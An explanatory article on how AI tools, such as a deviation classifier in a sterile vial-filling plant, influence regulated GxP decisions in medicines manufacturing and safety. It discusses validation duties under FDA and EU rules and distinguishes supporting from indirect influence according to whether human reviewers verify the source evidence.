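# Supporting and Indirect Influence of AI on Regulated Decisions in Medicines

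## Regulated decisions in medicines and where AI enters them

Companies that develop, make and sell medicines work under a set of quality rules known as GxP. These rules require qualified people to make certain decisions, such as whether a batch may leave the factory or whether a report of a side effect must go to the authorities. Artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly prepares the material for these decisions. It drafts a procedure, flags an image or suggests a category, and a person signs off on the result. Roughly, the AI has a supporting influence on the decision if that person checked the evidence behind its suggestion, and an indirect influence if they took the suggestion on trust.

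### The rules and what they protect

The "x" in GxP stands for a field of work. The UK's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), lists five in *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018). Good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers the making and testing of medicines, and good clinical practice (GCP) covers trials in people. Good laboratory practice (GLP) covers laboratory safety studies, many in animals, and good distribution practice (GDP) covers storage and transport. Good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP) covers drug safety, mainly the collection and assessment of side effect reports.

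A GxP decision is any decision that these rules govern, such as whether to release a batch from a factory. In a clinical trial, staff judge how much a protocol deviation matters. *Using Large Language Models for Advanced and Flexible Labelling of Protocol Deviations* (Zou, Popko and Gaudio, 2025) quotes the international definition of a deviation as "any change, divergence, or departure from the study design or procedures" in the trial's plan. A double dose, for example, may matter more than a blood sample taken a day late. In drug safety, a firm decides whether a report must go to a regulator, depending on factors such as whether the reaction was serious and whether the product information already lists it.

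The rules protect patient safety, product quality and data integrity, and a failure in one may not be visible in the others. Patient safety includes the safety of people in trials. Product quality means that each unit has the identity, strength and purity in its specification. MHRA defines data integrity as the degree to which data are complete, consistent, accurate, trustworthy and reliable for as long as they exist. If an analyst repeats a failed test until it passes and keeps only the last result, the batch may be good, but nobody can know that any more. Conversely, a thermometer that reads two degrees low yields a complete, unaltered and properly signed record of the wrong temperature. MHRA cautions that integrity controls do not guarantee the quality of the data.

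### The quality unit, its records and its examiners

Every drug maker has a quality unit, the people with the legal duty to approve or reject what the factory uses and produces. In the US, eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* sets out this duty (the eCFR is the online edition of the federal regulations). The unit approves or rejects ingredients, containers, packaging, labels and finished products, including products that another company makes under contract. It also approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects the identity, strength, quality or purity of the medicine. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the unit to review and approve all of a batch's production and control records before the batch is released. The firm must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, look at other batches that may share the problem, and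 write down its conclusions, even if the batch has already reached the market.

Many such problems reach the quality unit as deviations, which are departures from an approved procedure, specification or limit, such as when a balance drifts out of tolerance, an operator skips a step or a freezer warms up overnight. In *Deviation Handling and Quality Risk Management* (2013), a non-binding note for vaccine makers, the World Health Organization (WHO) suggests asking whether the event could affect the product or the process, and whether it contradicts or omits anything in an approved procedure or specification. If both answers are no, staff record an "incident" and carry on. If either answer is yes or uncertain, they handle the event as a deviation, and someone has to decide how serious it is.

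Computer systems that handle these records need validation, which is documented evidence that a system does what its intended use requires. MHRA expects the effort to match the system's complexity and risk. A pH meter or a balance may need only calibration, while a complex configurable system needs validation. A supplier's test results are not enough, because they do not cover the firm's settings or how the system fits into the firm's process.

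The audit trail is the part of an electronic record that keeps its history, which MHRA describes as the "who, what, when and why" of each action. If a reviewer changes a deviation from "minor" to "major", the trail records both classifications, the reviewer's name, the time and the reason. Users should not be able to edit the trail or turn it off.

In an inspection, a public authority examines a site, its records and its staff. The inspector acts under the law, and MHRA expects firms to give the authorities direct access to data on request. In *Guidance on GxP data integrity*, MHRA reports that it and its foreign counterparts found fundamental failures during laboratory, clinical, manufacturing and distribution inspections, and that many of these failures led to regulatory action. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can issue warning letters, which it publishes.

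An auditor, by contrast, works for a company, which may be the drug maker checking its own departments or a customer deciding whether to use a contract manufacturer or software supplier. The auditor's access comes from employment or a contract. A bad audit typically leads to a list of corrections or a lost order, whereas an inspection can lead to enforcement. Auditors and inspectors may still ask for the same records.

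### Where AI now enters

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, collects the uses of AI that companies raise with it. The list in its *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) ranges from drug discovery to safety monitoring. Several entries are marked "used or explored", and EMA does not present the list as complete, so it is better evidence of where companies want to use AI than of how much they already use it.

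Companies use or are exploring generative AI, which produces text on request, for drafting at every stage of a medicine's life. The drafts include regulatory submissions, technical documents and answers to regulators' queries. Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2026), in *The Role of Humans in the AI Age*, write that a language model may draft a package of validation documents in minutes instead of weeks, leaving people to verify and refine it. Some firms have also used AI to draft the documents that govern manufacturing. In April 2026 FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a drug manufacturer in Michigan. According to BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026), the firm had told FDA's investigators that it used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records, the templates from which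 a factory makes each batch. FDA responded that firms must review what they draft with AI.

Image analysis is an older use of AI. Some countries require every filled vial or syringe to be inspected. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the research-based pharmaceutical industry's international federation, reports that inspection by eye creates a bottleneck and that conventional image software rejects many good units. Machine learning can better distinguish a crack or particle from an optical effect, such as one caused by a thick liquid. With fewer false rejects, manufacturers re-inspect fewer units and waste less medicine.

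In drug safety, language models extract the patient, the drug and the reaction from text such as journal articles, doctors' letters and trial data. EMA's list includes coding reactions into a standard medical dictionary, translating text and writing case narratives. James Meckstroth, a quality executive, argues in BioPharm International's *GxP Inspection-Ready AI Tools* (2026) that people should remain accountable for judgements such as whether a reaction was serious or expected, whether the drug caused it and whether the firm must report it.

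Batch records are candidates for AI summaries because they are long. The eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* requires each record to include complete information on the production and control of the batch. IFPMA describes using generative AI for trend analysis, quality reports and summaries, with trained people responsible for the result. Summarizing a batch record is the same kind of use, and the summary has to omit most of the record.

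Human involvement varies a good deal across these uses. Stockton and colleagues apply a five-stage scale from the engineering society ISPE. They place most intake of side-effect reports at stage 2, where a person makes an active decision on every output. They place automated vial inspection at stage 4, where the software decides by itself and a person steps in only when an input or output falls outside a set range.

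Classifying deviations is a natural candidate for stage 2, since the input is a written report and the output is one of a few labels. Zou and colleagues at the drug maker Roche use language models to label protocol deviations in trials. There is less public information about factories, and no entry on EMA's list names the task. The commercial motive is still clear. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), a research agenda for AI in quality management, cites industry estimates that poor quality costs drug makers 25 to 40 per cent of operating expenses, against 4 to 8 per cent for semiconductor makers. One of the two sources for those figures dates from 2004, so they give only an order of magnitude.

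### A running example: classing deviations in a sterile plant

Consider a plant that fills vials with a sterile medicine for injection. It sterilises the liquid, the glass and the stoppers separately and brings them together in a very clean room. No later step sterilises the closed vial. Staff write a deviation report whenever something departs from an approved procedure or limit.

An AI system reads each report and proposes a class of "critical", "major" or "minor", with a rationale of two or three sentences. A reviewer from the quality unit sees the report and the proposal and may change the class, which takes effect only when the reviewer signs it. The pressure logs, batch records and laboratory results behind the report are stored in other systems, which the reviewer can open.

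The plant uses WHO's definitions, which depend on whether the deviation affects a quality attribute of the product, a critical process parameter, or equipment critical to the process or its control.

| Class | Test | Example from WHO | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | No such effect | Air pressure difference out of limits in a washing area | Description, correction, check that the correction worked, database entry |
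| Major | Such an effect, but harm to patients is unlikely | Air pressure difference out of limits in an aseptic filling area | The same steps, plus a decision on the batch where one applies, a root-cause investigation, and corrective and preventive action with a check that it worked |
| Critical | Such an effect, and harm to patients is highly probable | No acceptable sterilisation record for material that touches the product during aseptic filling | The same steps as for "major" |

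WHO offers these cases as illustrations only, and a firm with good reasons may class them differently. The first two rows describe the same fault in different rooms, so the reviewer needs to know where the fault happened and what was going on there at the time. Major and critical deviations lead to the same list of steps, though a critical deviation makes rejection of the batch far more likely. The largest procedural difference is between minor deviations and the rest, because a minor deviation does not necessarily need a root-cause investigation.

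Different people usually handle the later steps in processing a deviation. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* describes a workflow with a quality manager, subject experts, a corrective action owner and an approver. In this workflow, the person who investigates a deviation is not allowed to approve the resulting corrective action. Most of these people may never see a deviation signed as "minor".

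Suppose the pressure in the filling room drops below its limit for six minutes. Clean rooms are kept at a higher pressure than their surroundings so that air flows outwards, and a drop can let dirtier air in. In the report, the operator identifies the room only by number and adds that the pressure recovered on its own. The AI proposes classifying the event as "minor", citing the short duration and the recovery. Based on WHO's examples, it should be "major". If the reviewer signs "minor", staff write up the event, confirm that the pressure is back to normal and close the record.

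Nobody then investigates why the pressure fell. If a worn door seal was the cause, the seal stays in place for the next batch. Nor does anyone begin the search through other batches that US law requires for an unexplained discrepancy. The vials filled during those six minutes may be released with the rest. Most of them, perhaps all, will be sterile, but a contaminated vial can cause a bloodstream infection because an injection bypasses the skin and the gut. A sterility test on a small sample can easily miss contamination that affects only a few units.

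Other checks may still catch the error. The quality unit reviews the whole batch record before release, and air and surface samples from the room may show microbial growth. WHO also says that a minor deviation that recurs often enough should become a major one, though several batches may have left the plant by then. The opposite error, classifying a minor deviation as major, takes investigators away from events that need their attention.

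GMP Publishing's *Criticality classifications of deviations* (2020) lists releasing a batch before its deviation has been fully investigated as a "major" failing. Wrongly classifying a deviation as "minor" can lead to much the same release without visibly breaching the plant's own procedure, because the procedure does not require an investigation for that classification. A plant also cannot assume that its quality unit will notice. FDA described "systemic failures that allowed deficient investigations to persist undetected" by the quality unit in a case that did not involve AI, which the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported in *FDA cites firms for CGMP violations, failure to submit PMA application*.

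## Why a tool that makes no decision can still be regulated

In the sterile plant, the AI system only proposes a class for each deviation, and a reviewer signs. The argument that the plant must still validate the software, as well as train the reviewer, rests on three premises. A software supplier, or a project team short of time, may conclude that training is enough because only the reviewer makes a decision.

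1. The GxP rules attach to decisions, records and processes, whoever or whatever contributes to them.
2. An output that enters the basis of a decision can make the decision wrong.
3. A signature shows who is accountable for a decision. It does not show that the signer examined the evidence.

A human signature therefore does not by itself exempt a tool from the rules. How much testing the tool needs depends on the risk. Those who object usually compare the tool to a reference book, a spreadsheet or a junior colleague's draft, and say that nobody validates those.

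### The rules attach to records and processes

The main US text is eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, which dates from 1978 and binds drug makers. It allows firms to use computers and other equipment that "will perform a function satisfactorily" if they routinely calibrate, inspect or check it under a written programme and keep the records. Firms that use computers must also ensure that only authorised staff change master production records or other records, and must check the accuracy of the system's inputs and outputs. How often and how thoroughly they check depends on the system's complexity and reliability.

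These rules apply whether or not the equipment makes decisions. A balance makes no decisions, but staff act on the weight it shows, so a faulty balance can spoil a batch. The same regulations, Part 211, even have sections on lighting and plumbing, according to the contents list in the legal database Counsel Stack.

The word "validation" appears in § 211.68 only in a special case, where a computer performs laboratory calculations and the firm keeps validation data in place of a backup file. The parallel rule for medical gases, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 213.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, is more direct: systems that "record, store, or use data shall be appropriately validated". For other medicines, § 211.68 requires proper performance and accurate output.

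The EU counterpart is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), part of the EU's guidance on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It applies to "all forms of computerised systems" that firms use in GMP activities. Firms should validate each application, with the extent of validation based on a documented assessment of the risks to patients, data and product. They should also keep an up-to-date list of all relevant systems and what each one does. Where a system replaces a manual operation, the overall risk of the process should not increase. This last requirement matters for the deviation classifier because, if reviewers used to read each report without a suggested class and now start from one, the software has taken over part of their work, even though they still sign.

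The 2025 draft revision of *Annex 11* comes from EU inspectors and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates. It would require a firm to write down the functions it "has automated and is relying on" and to base validation on that description. Firms would also need alarms wherever they rely on a system to notify them of an event that calls for action. Both requirements depend on how people use the software, regardless of who makes the final decision. The draft's glossary defines a computerised system as a function that trained personnel perform with a computer, which makes the reviewer part of the system.

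*European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported from an industry conference in April that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments and expected to finish its review over the summer. According to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors aim to give the Commission a final text in the fourth quarter of 2026. The 2011 text applies until the Commission adopts a new version. The plan has the same target date for a new Annex 22 on AI, whose draft was the subject of EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026).

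Makers of animal medicines already face stricter law. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* (2026) explains that their GMP rules, including those on computerised systems, have been binding since 16 July 2026, with "shall" in place of "should". The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025) calls for records of all activities that "directly or indirectly" may affect product quality. A preamble has less legal force than an article, and this passage concerns records rather than software, but the Commission evidently considered an indirect effect enough to justify regulation.

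A tool that only gives advice can still fall under § 211.68, because the class it proposes and its rationale become part of the deviation record, and § 211.68 covers the accuracy of records and data that come out of a computer. There is some force in the objection that all these texts concern equipment that does something, since the drafters of 1978 did not have a text classifier in mind and neither § 211.68 nor the 2011 annex mentions AI. But lawyers who advise the industry also apply the existing rules to AI. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) treats AI as a GMP control that firms must justify, govern and defend "like any other".

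### Errors that pass through a person

The second premise is open to question because a competent reviewer checks the output before the decision is made. If the AI proposes "minor" for a pressure drop in the filling room, the reviewer can look up the room number and change the class, so the tool's error may not matter.

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) explains, for software in general, why a tool that makes no decision can still be regulated. FDA issued the final guidance in September 2025 and replaced it on 3 February 2026 to match new US device regulations, which incorporate the international quality standard ISO 13485. FDA wrote it for makers of medical devices, and its recommendations are not binding. FDA's drug centre was consulted, but drug makers must still comply with Part 211. A vial-filling plant can use the guidance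 to understand how FDA reasons, but not as its legal basis.

The guidance considers software to be used "directly" if it automates production, inspection, testing or a quality system process, collects or processes data from these, or maintains a quality record. Software is used "to support" production or the quality system if it tests or monitors other software, or automates general record-keeping outside the quality record. Device makers must validate both kinds, though FDA says supporting software often carries less risk, so validating it may take less effort.

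FDA's distinction between "direct" and "support" uses of AI does not depend on whether a person approves the output. The deviation classifier automates part of a quality system process, so FDA's scheme would treat it as "direct" use, even though it has no direct influence on the decision because nothing takes effect until the reviewer signs. A firm that classifies its AI as "support" because a human has the final say has misapplied the category.

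The human check does matter at the next step, where the firm rates each function by what would happen if it failed. A function poses a "high process risk" if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. All other functions are "not high process risk", either because failure would cause no quality problem or because the problem would not endanger anyone. A failure can be foreseeable without being likely, as in FDA's example of a power outage. FDA acknowledges that risk is a spectrum and lets a firm call a function "intermediate", but the advice for the lower level then applies.

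For high-risk functions, FDA suggests scripted testing, in which testers follow written test cases, or a mix of scripted and unscripted testing. The rigour should match the possible harm to the patient or user. For other functions, unscripted testing may be enough. Testers might follow realistic sequences of use, try the kinds of input that have caused failures before, or explore the software with only broad objectives. A firm may also choose unscripted tests for a high-risk function if they suit it better. FDA recommends that the firm record the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests and any faults, whether the software is acceptable, and who tested it and when.

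FDA's examples show how the rating works. A "nonconformance" in the table is a failure to meet a requirement, roughly what a drug maker would handle as a deviation.

| Function | What people or other controls do | Risk level | Assurance in FDA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders materials and delivers them to production | A qualified person checks the materials before use | Not high ("intermediate") | Supplier evaluation, configuration and any remaining steps the process risk calls for |
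| Does the same and also checks the materials | No prior check by a person | High | Steps that match the risk to the patient or user |
| Asks the user whether product already on the market needs correction or removal | The user decides | High | Detailed scripted tests, with repeat runs in various scenarios |
| Opens a nonconformance record and assigns an owner | Staff separate and label the affected product | Not high | Exploratory testing |
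| Graphs nonconformance data in a spreadsheet | Other controls and inspections stop faulty product from leaving | Not high | Exploratory testing |
| Offers a help menu | Nothing specific | Not high | Nothing beyond supplier evaluation, a capability assessment and installation |

In the first two rows, a qualified person's check lowers the rating from high to intermediate. That is a good reason to test a tool less, but the duty to validate it remains. The person in the first row checks the materials directly. Reading a message from the software that the materials are correct would not be the same safeguard.

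The third row is closer to the sterile plant case. The software only prompts a person to consider a recall, and the person decides. FDA still rates the function as high risk because, if the prompt fails to appear, a necessary correction or removal may never start. An incorrect "minor" classification can likewise prevent a necessary investigation.

The rating of a summary also depends on how it is used. FDA puts the reporting functions of a business analytics package, which summarise data and draw graphs, at the lower level on the assumption that the software "is not intended to inform quality decisions". That assumption would not hold if a reviewer read an AI summary of a batch record before release.

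The deviation classifier looks like a high-risk function on FDA's test, at least where the reviewer normally sees only the report and the proposal. FDA's lower-risk examples include the routing of corrective actions and the automated logging of complaints, but the classifier does more than route a record, because it proposes a judgement about what the record means. The plant could also cite its later inspections, tests and process monitoring, which FDA allows firms to count towards a lighter effort, but these safeguards may not be enough for contamination that affects only a few vials.

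The guidance gives firms only limited help with AI. FDA lists machine learning among the tools its approach can apply to, but none of the worked examples involves it, and the guidance sets no accuracy thresholds. A scripted test of the classifier might consist of past deviation reports with agreed classes. Testers would need to run each report several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same text.

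### What a signature records

Under the 2011 annex, an electronic signature should have the same effect within the company as a handwritten one, remain permanently linked to its record, and include the date and time. The PIC/S draft would add the signer's full name and username and, where applicable, the person's role and the meaning of the signature, such as "reviewer" or "approver". Neither list covers what the signer read, so a reviewer who compares the pressure log with the batch record leaves the same signature as one who glances at the AI's rationale and agrees.

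The veterinary regulation defines "signed" as "the record of the individual who performed a particular action or review". By signing, a reviewer therefore states that a review took place, which is some evidence that it did. But the statement may be untrue, and even if it is true, it does not show whether the reviewer examined the source evidence or only the AI's account of it.

Making a person accountable for a decision does not remove the need to regulate the tool that supports it. Accountability gives that person a reason to look for mistakes, but the European Commission also set expectations for the tool. In the EU, a Qualified Person, a named expert with legal responsibility for the batch, certifies each batch before release. Annex 11 reserves that certification for Qualified Persons and has them sign electronically when they certify in a computerised system. It also expects the firm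 to validate the system, which would be redundant if the signature were enough.

FDA also treats capturing signatures mainly as a compliance matter. In its examples, an electronic signature function does not pose a high process risk, because its failure could breach requirements but would not foreseeably compromise safety.

### Books, spreadsheets and junior colleagues

The objector's best comparison is with a reference book, but a book gives every reader the same general text and leaves them to apply it to the case at hand. The classifier does this itself, and its output concerns this room and this pressure drop. A firm does not validate a printed book under § 211.68 or Annex 11, because a book is neither equipment nor a computerised system. FDA's closest example to a book is the help menu, which needs no testing of its own. A search tool that displayed the right procedure unaltered would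 be much closer to a book, but the firm would still want to know that the tool does not return withdrawn versions.

The rules already cover spreadsheets, even though a spreadsheet does not decide whether to release a batch. Spreadsheets are therefore a poor example for the objection that a tool that makes no decision should not be regulated. FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that enters the time and temperature readings of a curing process into a commercial spreadsheet. The supplier's own testing and a correct installation may be enough for that use. If the manufacturer adds a formula that calculates statistics to monitor whether the process is suitable, it may have to validate the formula. Spreadsheets are also easier to check than a language model, since anyone with a calculator can rework a formula.

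The rules require junior colleagues to be qualified, although nobody validates them. Part 211 has a section on the qualifications of personnel and another on consultants, whose job is to advise. The European Commission expects everyone involved with a computerised system to have appropriate qualifications, access rights and defined responsibilities. By the time a trainee's draft reaches the reviewer, the firm should have grounds to believe that the trainee can do the work. An AI system has no such qualifications or training record, and validation is the nearest equivalent. The comparison with a junior colleague therefore supports regulating the tool, because a person who contributes to a decision without making it must still be fit for the task.

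The objector is right that the reviewer owes both drafts the same scrutiny, and FDA took the same position on AI-drafted documents in its letter to Purolea. But the trainee and the classifier are not interchangeable. A reviewer can ask a trainee which records they looked at, and a trainee who is unsure about a room number can go and check it. The classifier in the sterile plant receives only the text of the report. It also handles every report, so a weakness with room numbers affects the whole plant, whereas a trainee's misunderstanding affects only the reports they draft.

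### Which tools fall outside

FDA generally does not require device makers to validate general business software, such as email and accounting, or infrastructure that is not specific to production or the quality system, such as networking, user authentication and backup. It also does not require them to validate a debugger that programmers use while writing a quality system application and remove before the application goes live.

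Whether a tool is regulated depends more on how it is used than on what the product is. FDA's guidance treats cloud storage as infrastructure, but a firm that keeps its quality records there is using it directly as part of the quality system. Similarly, a general-purpose chatbot is outside regulation when staff use it to write canteen notices, but if a reviewer pastes in a deviation report and asks the chatbot to classify it, the firm is using the chatbot in a GMP activity. This is true even if the supplier never intended that use and the chatbot is missing from the firm's list of systems.

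A rough test is to ask whether a wrong output could change any GxP decision, record or process. If it could not, the second premise does not apply and the argument fails. For example, if the plant tries a new classifier on deviations it closed last year and no reviewer sees the results, the output cannot affect those decisions. But once the plant cites the trial as evidence that the classifier works, a wrong output could affect a GxP decision or record.

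Taken literally, though, the test is too broad. It would cover email, because a delayed message about a pressure drop could lead to a wrong decision, yet FDA excludes email. The firm must also be using the tool for a task that belongs specifically to production or the quality system. FDA's draft guidance on the credibility of AI has its own exclusions. For ordinary software, FDA recommends that firms document how they decide whether a function is part of production or the quality system, including when they decide to leave a tool out.

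## What separates supporting influence from indirect influence

If two reviewers at the sterile plant sign the same proposal, one after checking the pressure log and the other because they trusted the AI's rationale, only the second reviewer's decision depends on the AI being right.

### The three terms

An AI output has direct influence on a decision if it takes effect without a person deciding first. It has indirect influence if a person makes the decision but relies on the output without verifying it against the source evidence. It has supporting influence if it helps a person who verifies it independently and could defend the decision from the source evidence alone.

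Source evidence means the original records, images, samples or measurements behind the AI's output, such as the pressure log for the filling room. One way to test for supporting influence is to imagine the AI's proposal and rationale deleted from the file. If the reviewer could still explain to an inspector why the deviation is "major", the AI only supported the decision.

No GxP regulation appears to define supporting and indirect influence as a pair, and usage differs between firms. Among published schemes, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) comes close to making the distinction. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) wrote it with experts from regulators, companies and universities. It lists factors that determine a tool's "degree of influence", including how much weight the output has against other information, how much humans are involved,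 and whether the tool is merely assistive, but it does not use them to define classes of influence.

Suppliers and consultants classify AI tools mostly by purpose. Certify Consulting, which advises drug makers, counts any AI "making or influencing" batch release or quality decisions as having direct impact, and AI that supports scheduling, maintenance prediction or training as having indirect impact. Under this scheme, the deviation classifier has direct impact however carefully the reviewer checks it.

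The AI developer TechnoLynx classifies models by their effect on the product. In its *What GxP Compliance Actually Requires for AI Software in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), a vision model that inspects tablets has a direct effect, and a model that predicts equipment failure has an indirect one. If the failure would affect the product, the prediction model's GxP status depends on whether the model is "the primary control or a supplementary signal", which is close to a question about reliance. However, TechnoLynx's *How to Classify and Validate AI/ML Software Under GAMP 5* uses "supporting GxP decisions" for a middle tier of risk, below direct impact and autonomous decisions.

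The consultancy EY would allow a generative model to draft deviation reports if, among other constraints, the system clearly establishes that the model supports the decision. A firm can state this in a procedure, but whether it is true depends on what reviewers do with the drafts. A drug maker therefore needs its own definitions and should ask what a supplier means by "supporting".

### A test for reliance

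The working test is whether the actual reviewer, following the procedure in use, would have decided differently from the AI's proposal if the output had been wrong. If so, the influence is supporting. If the reviewer would have signed the wrong output, the influence is indirect.

The test needs a wrong output because careful and careless reviewers both agree with a right one. Campagner and colleagues (2026) separate influence from agreement in the same way. They applied new measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. The clinicians' decisions matched the AI's advice up to 81 per cent of the time, but the AI's influence varied, as did how appropriately the clinicians relied on it.

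The choice of imagined error also matters. Almost any reviewer would reject a rating of "critical" for a flickering corridor light, so catching that mistake shows little about how much the reviewer relies on the AI. The useful errors to consider are ones that the classifier could plausibly make and that could harm someone, such as mistaking the filling room for a washing area. Reliance comes in degrees, and a reviewer who would catch gross errors independently may still rely on the AI when errors are subtle.

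The words "this reviewer" and "this procedure" mean that the test applies under real working conditions. Ballerini (2026) points out in *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control* that a reviewer without enough expertise may assume the system is correct, and that evaluation gets worse as the volume of outputs grows. A reviewer who has permission to open the pressure log but must sign forty reports before noon may well fail a test that they would pass on a quiet day.

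The test does not depend on the model's accuracy. The number of wrong decisions is roughly the number of wrong outputs, which depends on the model, multiplied by the share that reviewers let through, which depends on the workflow. Suppose two plants each use AI to classify 1,000 deviations a year. In the first, the AI gets 50 wrong and reviewers catch 90% of these errors, leaving five. In the second, a better model gets only five wrong, but reviewers catch none, so five also remain. The AI's influence is still largely supporting in the first plant and indirect in the second. If both models got worse after an update, the second plant would have no effective review to catch the additional errors.

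A firm can therefore change the AI's influence without changing the AI itself. If the plant removed the link to the pressure log from the reviewer's screen, reviewers would open the log less often and rely more on the proposal. James Meckstroth argues in BioPharm International that a change to the human workflow can alter the risk even when the model stays the same, and that for many GxP uses the most meaningful thing to test is the human and AI working together.

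### The older split between direct-impact and indirect-impact systems

Engineers in the industry have long used similar words for equipment. Vaisala (2025), a maker of measuring instruments, quotes a 2007 ISPE guide that describes an "indirect impact system" as one that should have no direct impact on product quality but typically supports a system that does. Engineers design and commission it under good engineering practice only. In the sterile plant, the ventilation that keeps the filling room clean would probably count as a direct-impact system, and the chilled-water supply for that ventilation as an indirect-impact one.

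The indirect impact category is now less widely used. According to GMP Publishing, schemes usually distinguish only direct impact from no impact, and the boundaries of indirect impact are "somewhat fluid". *ISPE publishes revised Guideline on Commissioning and Qualification*, a trade news item, reports that the term is absent from the second edition of ISPE's commissioning and qualification guide. Plants with older procedures may still use it.

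Impact, in ISPE's sense, describes how equipment relates to the product, whereas influence describes how far a person depends on an output. Confusing the two could lead to too little testing of the AI. Equipment with indirect impact could be tested less because another system stood between it and the product, but an AI with indirect influence needs more testing because the person between it and the decision has not checked the evidence. The word "support" is also misleading, because ISPE used it to define indirect-impact systems.

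### Autonomy is a separate question

ISPE's July 2025 guide on AI, part of its GAMP series on computerised systems, ranks AI by autonomy in five stages, which Stockton and colleagues restate. The last column of the table is not part of ISPE's scale.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs in parallel to the process | Decide without it | None |
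| 2 | Supports decisions | Take an active decision on every output | Supporting or indirect |
| 3 | Carries out a step and makes decisions | Control and correct it | Direct if the output takes effect before anyone checks it, otherwise as in stage 2 |
| 4 | Makes decisions, controls itself and signals when inputs or outputs leave a set range | Step in after a signal | Direct, except where someone steps in |
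| 5 | Makes decisions, controls and corrects itself | No routine part in the decision | Direct |

Autonomy describes who acts, while influence describes what the decision is based on. At stage 2, a person acts on every output but may or may not have looked at the evidence, so the stage alone doesn't determine whether the AI's influence is supporting or indirect. Stockton and colleagues place most intake of side-effect reports at this stage, along with the analysis of medical scans. A radiologist makes the final assessment of the scan, which is the source evidence, so an AI that marks suspicious areas can have a supporting influence. A drug-safety reviewer, by contrast, might check that the extracted patient, drug and reaction look plausible without reading the doctor's letter. The AI's influence is then indirect, even though the reviewer has approved every output. Stockton and colleagues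 warn that oversight has to go beyond verifying the extracted data, because the model may miss a severe event.

A translation tool described by CIOMS could move from supporting to indirect influence without any change in the software. A drug company and its vendor have used it since 2021 to translate side-effect reports into English. A human translator checks every translation, but fewer than 10 per cent now need correction, so the team is considering checking only samples. Under the full check, the AI supports the translator, who can compare each sentence with the original.

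With sampling, most translations would reach the English-speaking safety staff unchecked. They could not easily check the translations themselves, because the original documents stay with the local teams that received them. The AI would then have an indirect influence on every later judgement that relied on an unchecked translation, such as whether the reaction was serious. The low correction rate is a reasonable argument for accepting this risk, but the influence would still be indirect.

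### One classifier in four workflows

In the earlier example, the AI proposes to call the six-minute pressure drop in the filling room "minor" when it should be "major". The effect of that error depends on how the plant has arranged the work.

| Workflow | Autonomy stage | What happens to the wrong "minor" | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI runs unseen in parallel | 1 | It goes into a test file | None |
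| The reviewer classes from the file, then sees the proposal | 2 | It conflicts with the reviewer's own "major" | Supporting |
| The reviewer sees the proposal and reads only its summary | 2 | The reviewer signs it | Indirect |
| Only reports the AI flags reach a reviewer | Closest to 4 | It takes effect and the record closes | Direct for unflagged reports; supporting or indirect for flagged ones |

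In the parallel run, the reviewer would make the same decision whatever the AI proposed, but only as long as no one sees the AI's outputs. If someone at the plant compared the two sets of classes each month and reopened the cases where they differed, the AI would begin to influence which deviations were reviewed again.

When the reviewer works from the file first, the AI's wrong proposal cannot affect the initial judgement. The reviewer may still replace a correct "major" with "minor" because the AI's rationale is worded confidently, and the decision would then follow the wrong output. The AI's influence therefore counts as supporting only if the procedure requires the reviewer to record a class before seeing the proposal, and then to justify any change from the source evidence. The file must also contain that evidence. If it contains only the operator's report, the reviewer and the AI both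 have only a room number to work from and can make the same mistake. This workflow saves little time because the reviewer still does the whole job, but the AI may catch some of the reviewer's mistakes.

A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary learns that the pressure fell for six minutes and recovered. The proposed class fits that account, but the summary omits which room was affected, the fact that could reveal the error. An experienced reviewer might ask about the room and sometimes catch the error. But the procedure does not require the question, and a firm should not classify its workflow based on checks that reviewers only sometimes make on their own initiative.

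The plant's current arrangement falls between the last two. The reviewer sees both the proposal and the operator's report, and can choose to open the logs. As long as opening them is optional and the report gives only a room number, the plant should treat the influence as indirect.

Firms are most likely to misdescribe the flags-only workflow, because a qualified person does review deviations every day. Ballerini observes that many systems said to have a human in the loop really have people who monitor them from outside. The AI's failure to flag the pressure-drop report is itself an output, and it takes effect with no human decision. A manager may well have approved the threshold for flagging, but as a general rule, perhaps months earlier, and without knowing about this event. The firm could argue that this approval was the human decision, but the GxP decision is the classing of each deviation,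 and no person classed this one.

The same output can also influence a later decision. When the quality unit reviews the batch for release, it finds a closed deviation classified as minor. If the reviewer accepts that classification without reassessing it, the AI indirectly influences the release decision, in addition to directly influencing the classification.

### Influence by omission

Many AI tools only select what people will look at, without proposing a decision. Their users never see what the tool leaves out, such as an unflagged deviation, so they can verify only what it shows them.

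Precision is the share of the items selected by an AI tool that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that the tool selects. People who review the selected items learn the precision as they work, but CIOMS notes that a sample of those items is not useful for estimating recall.

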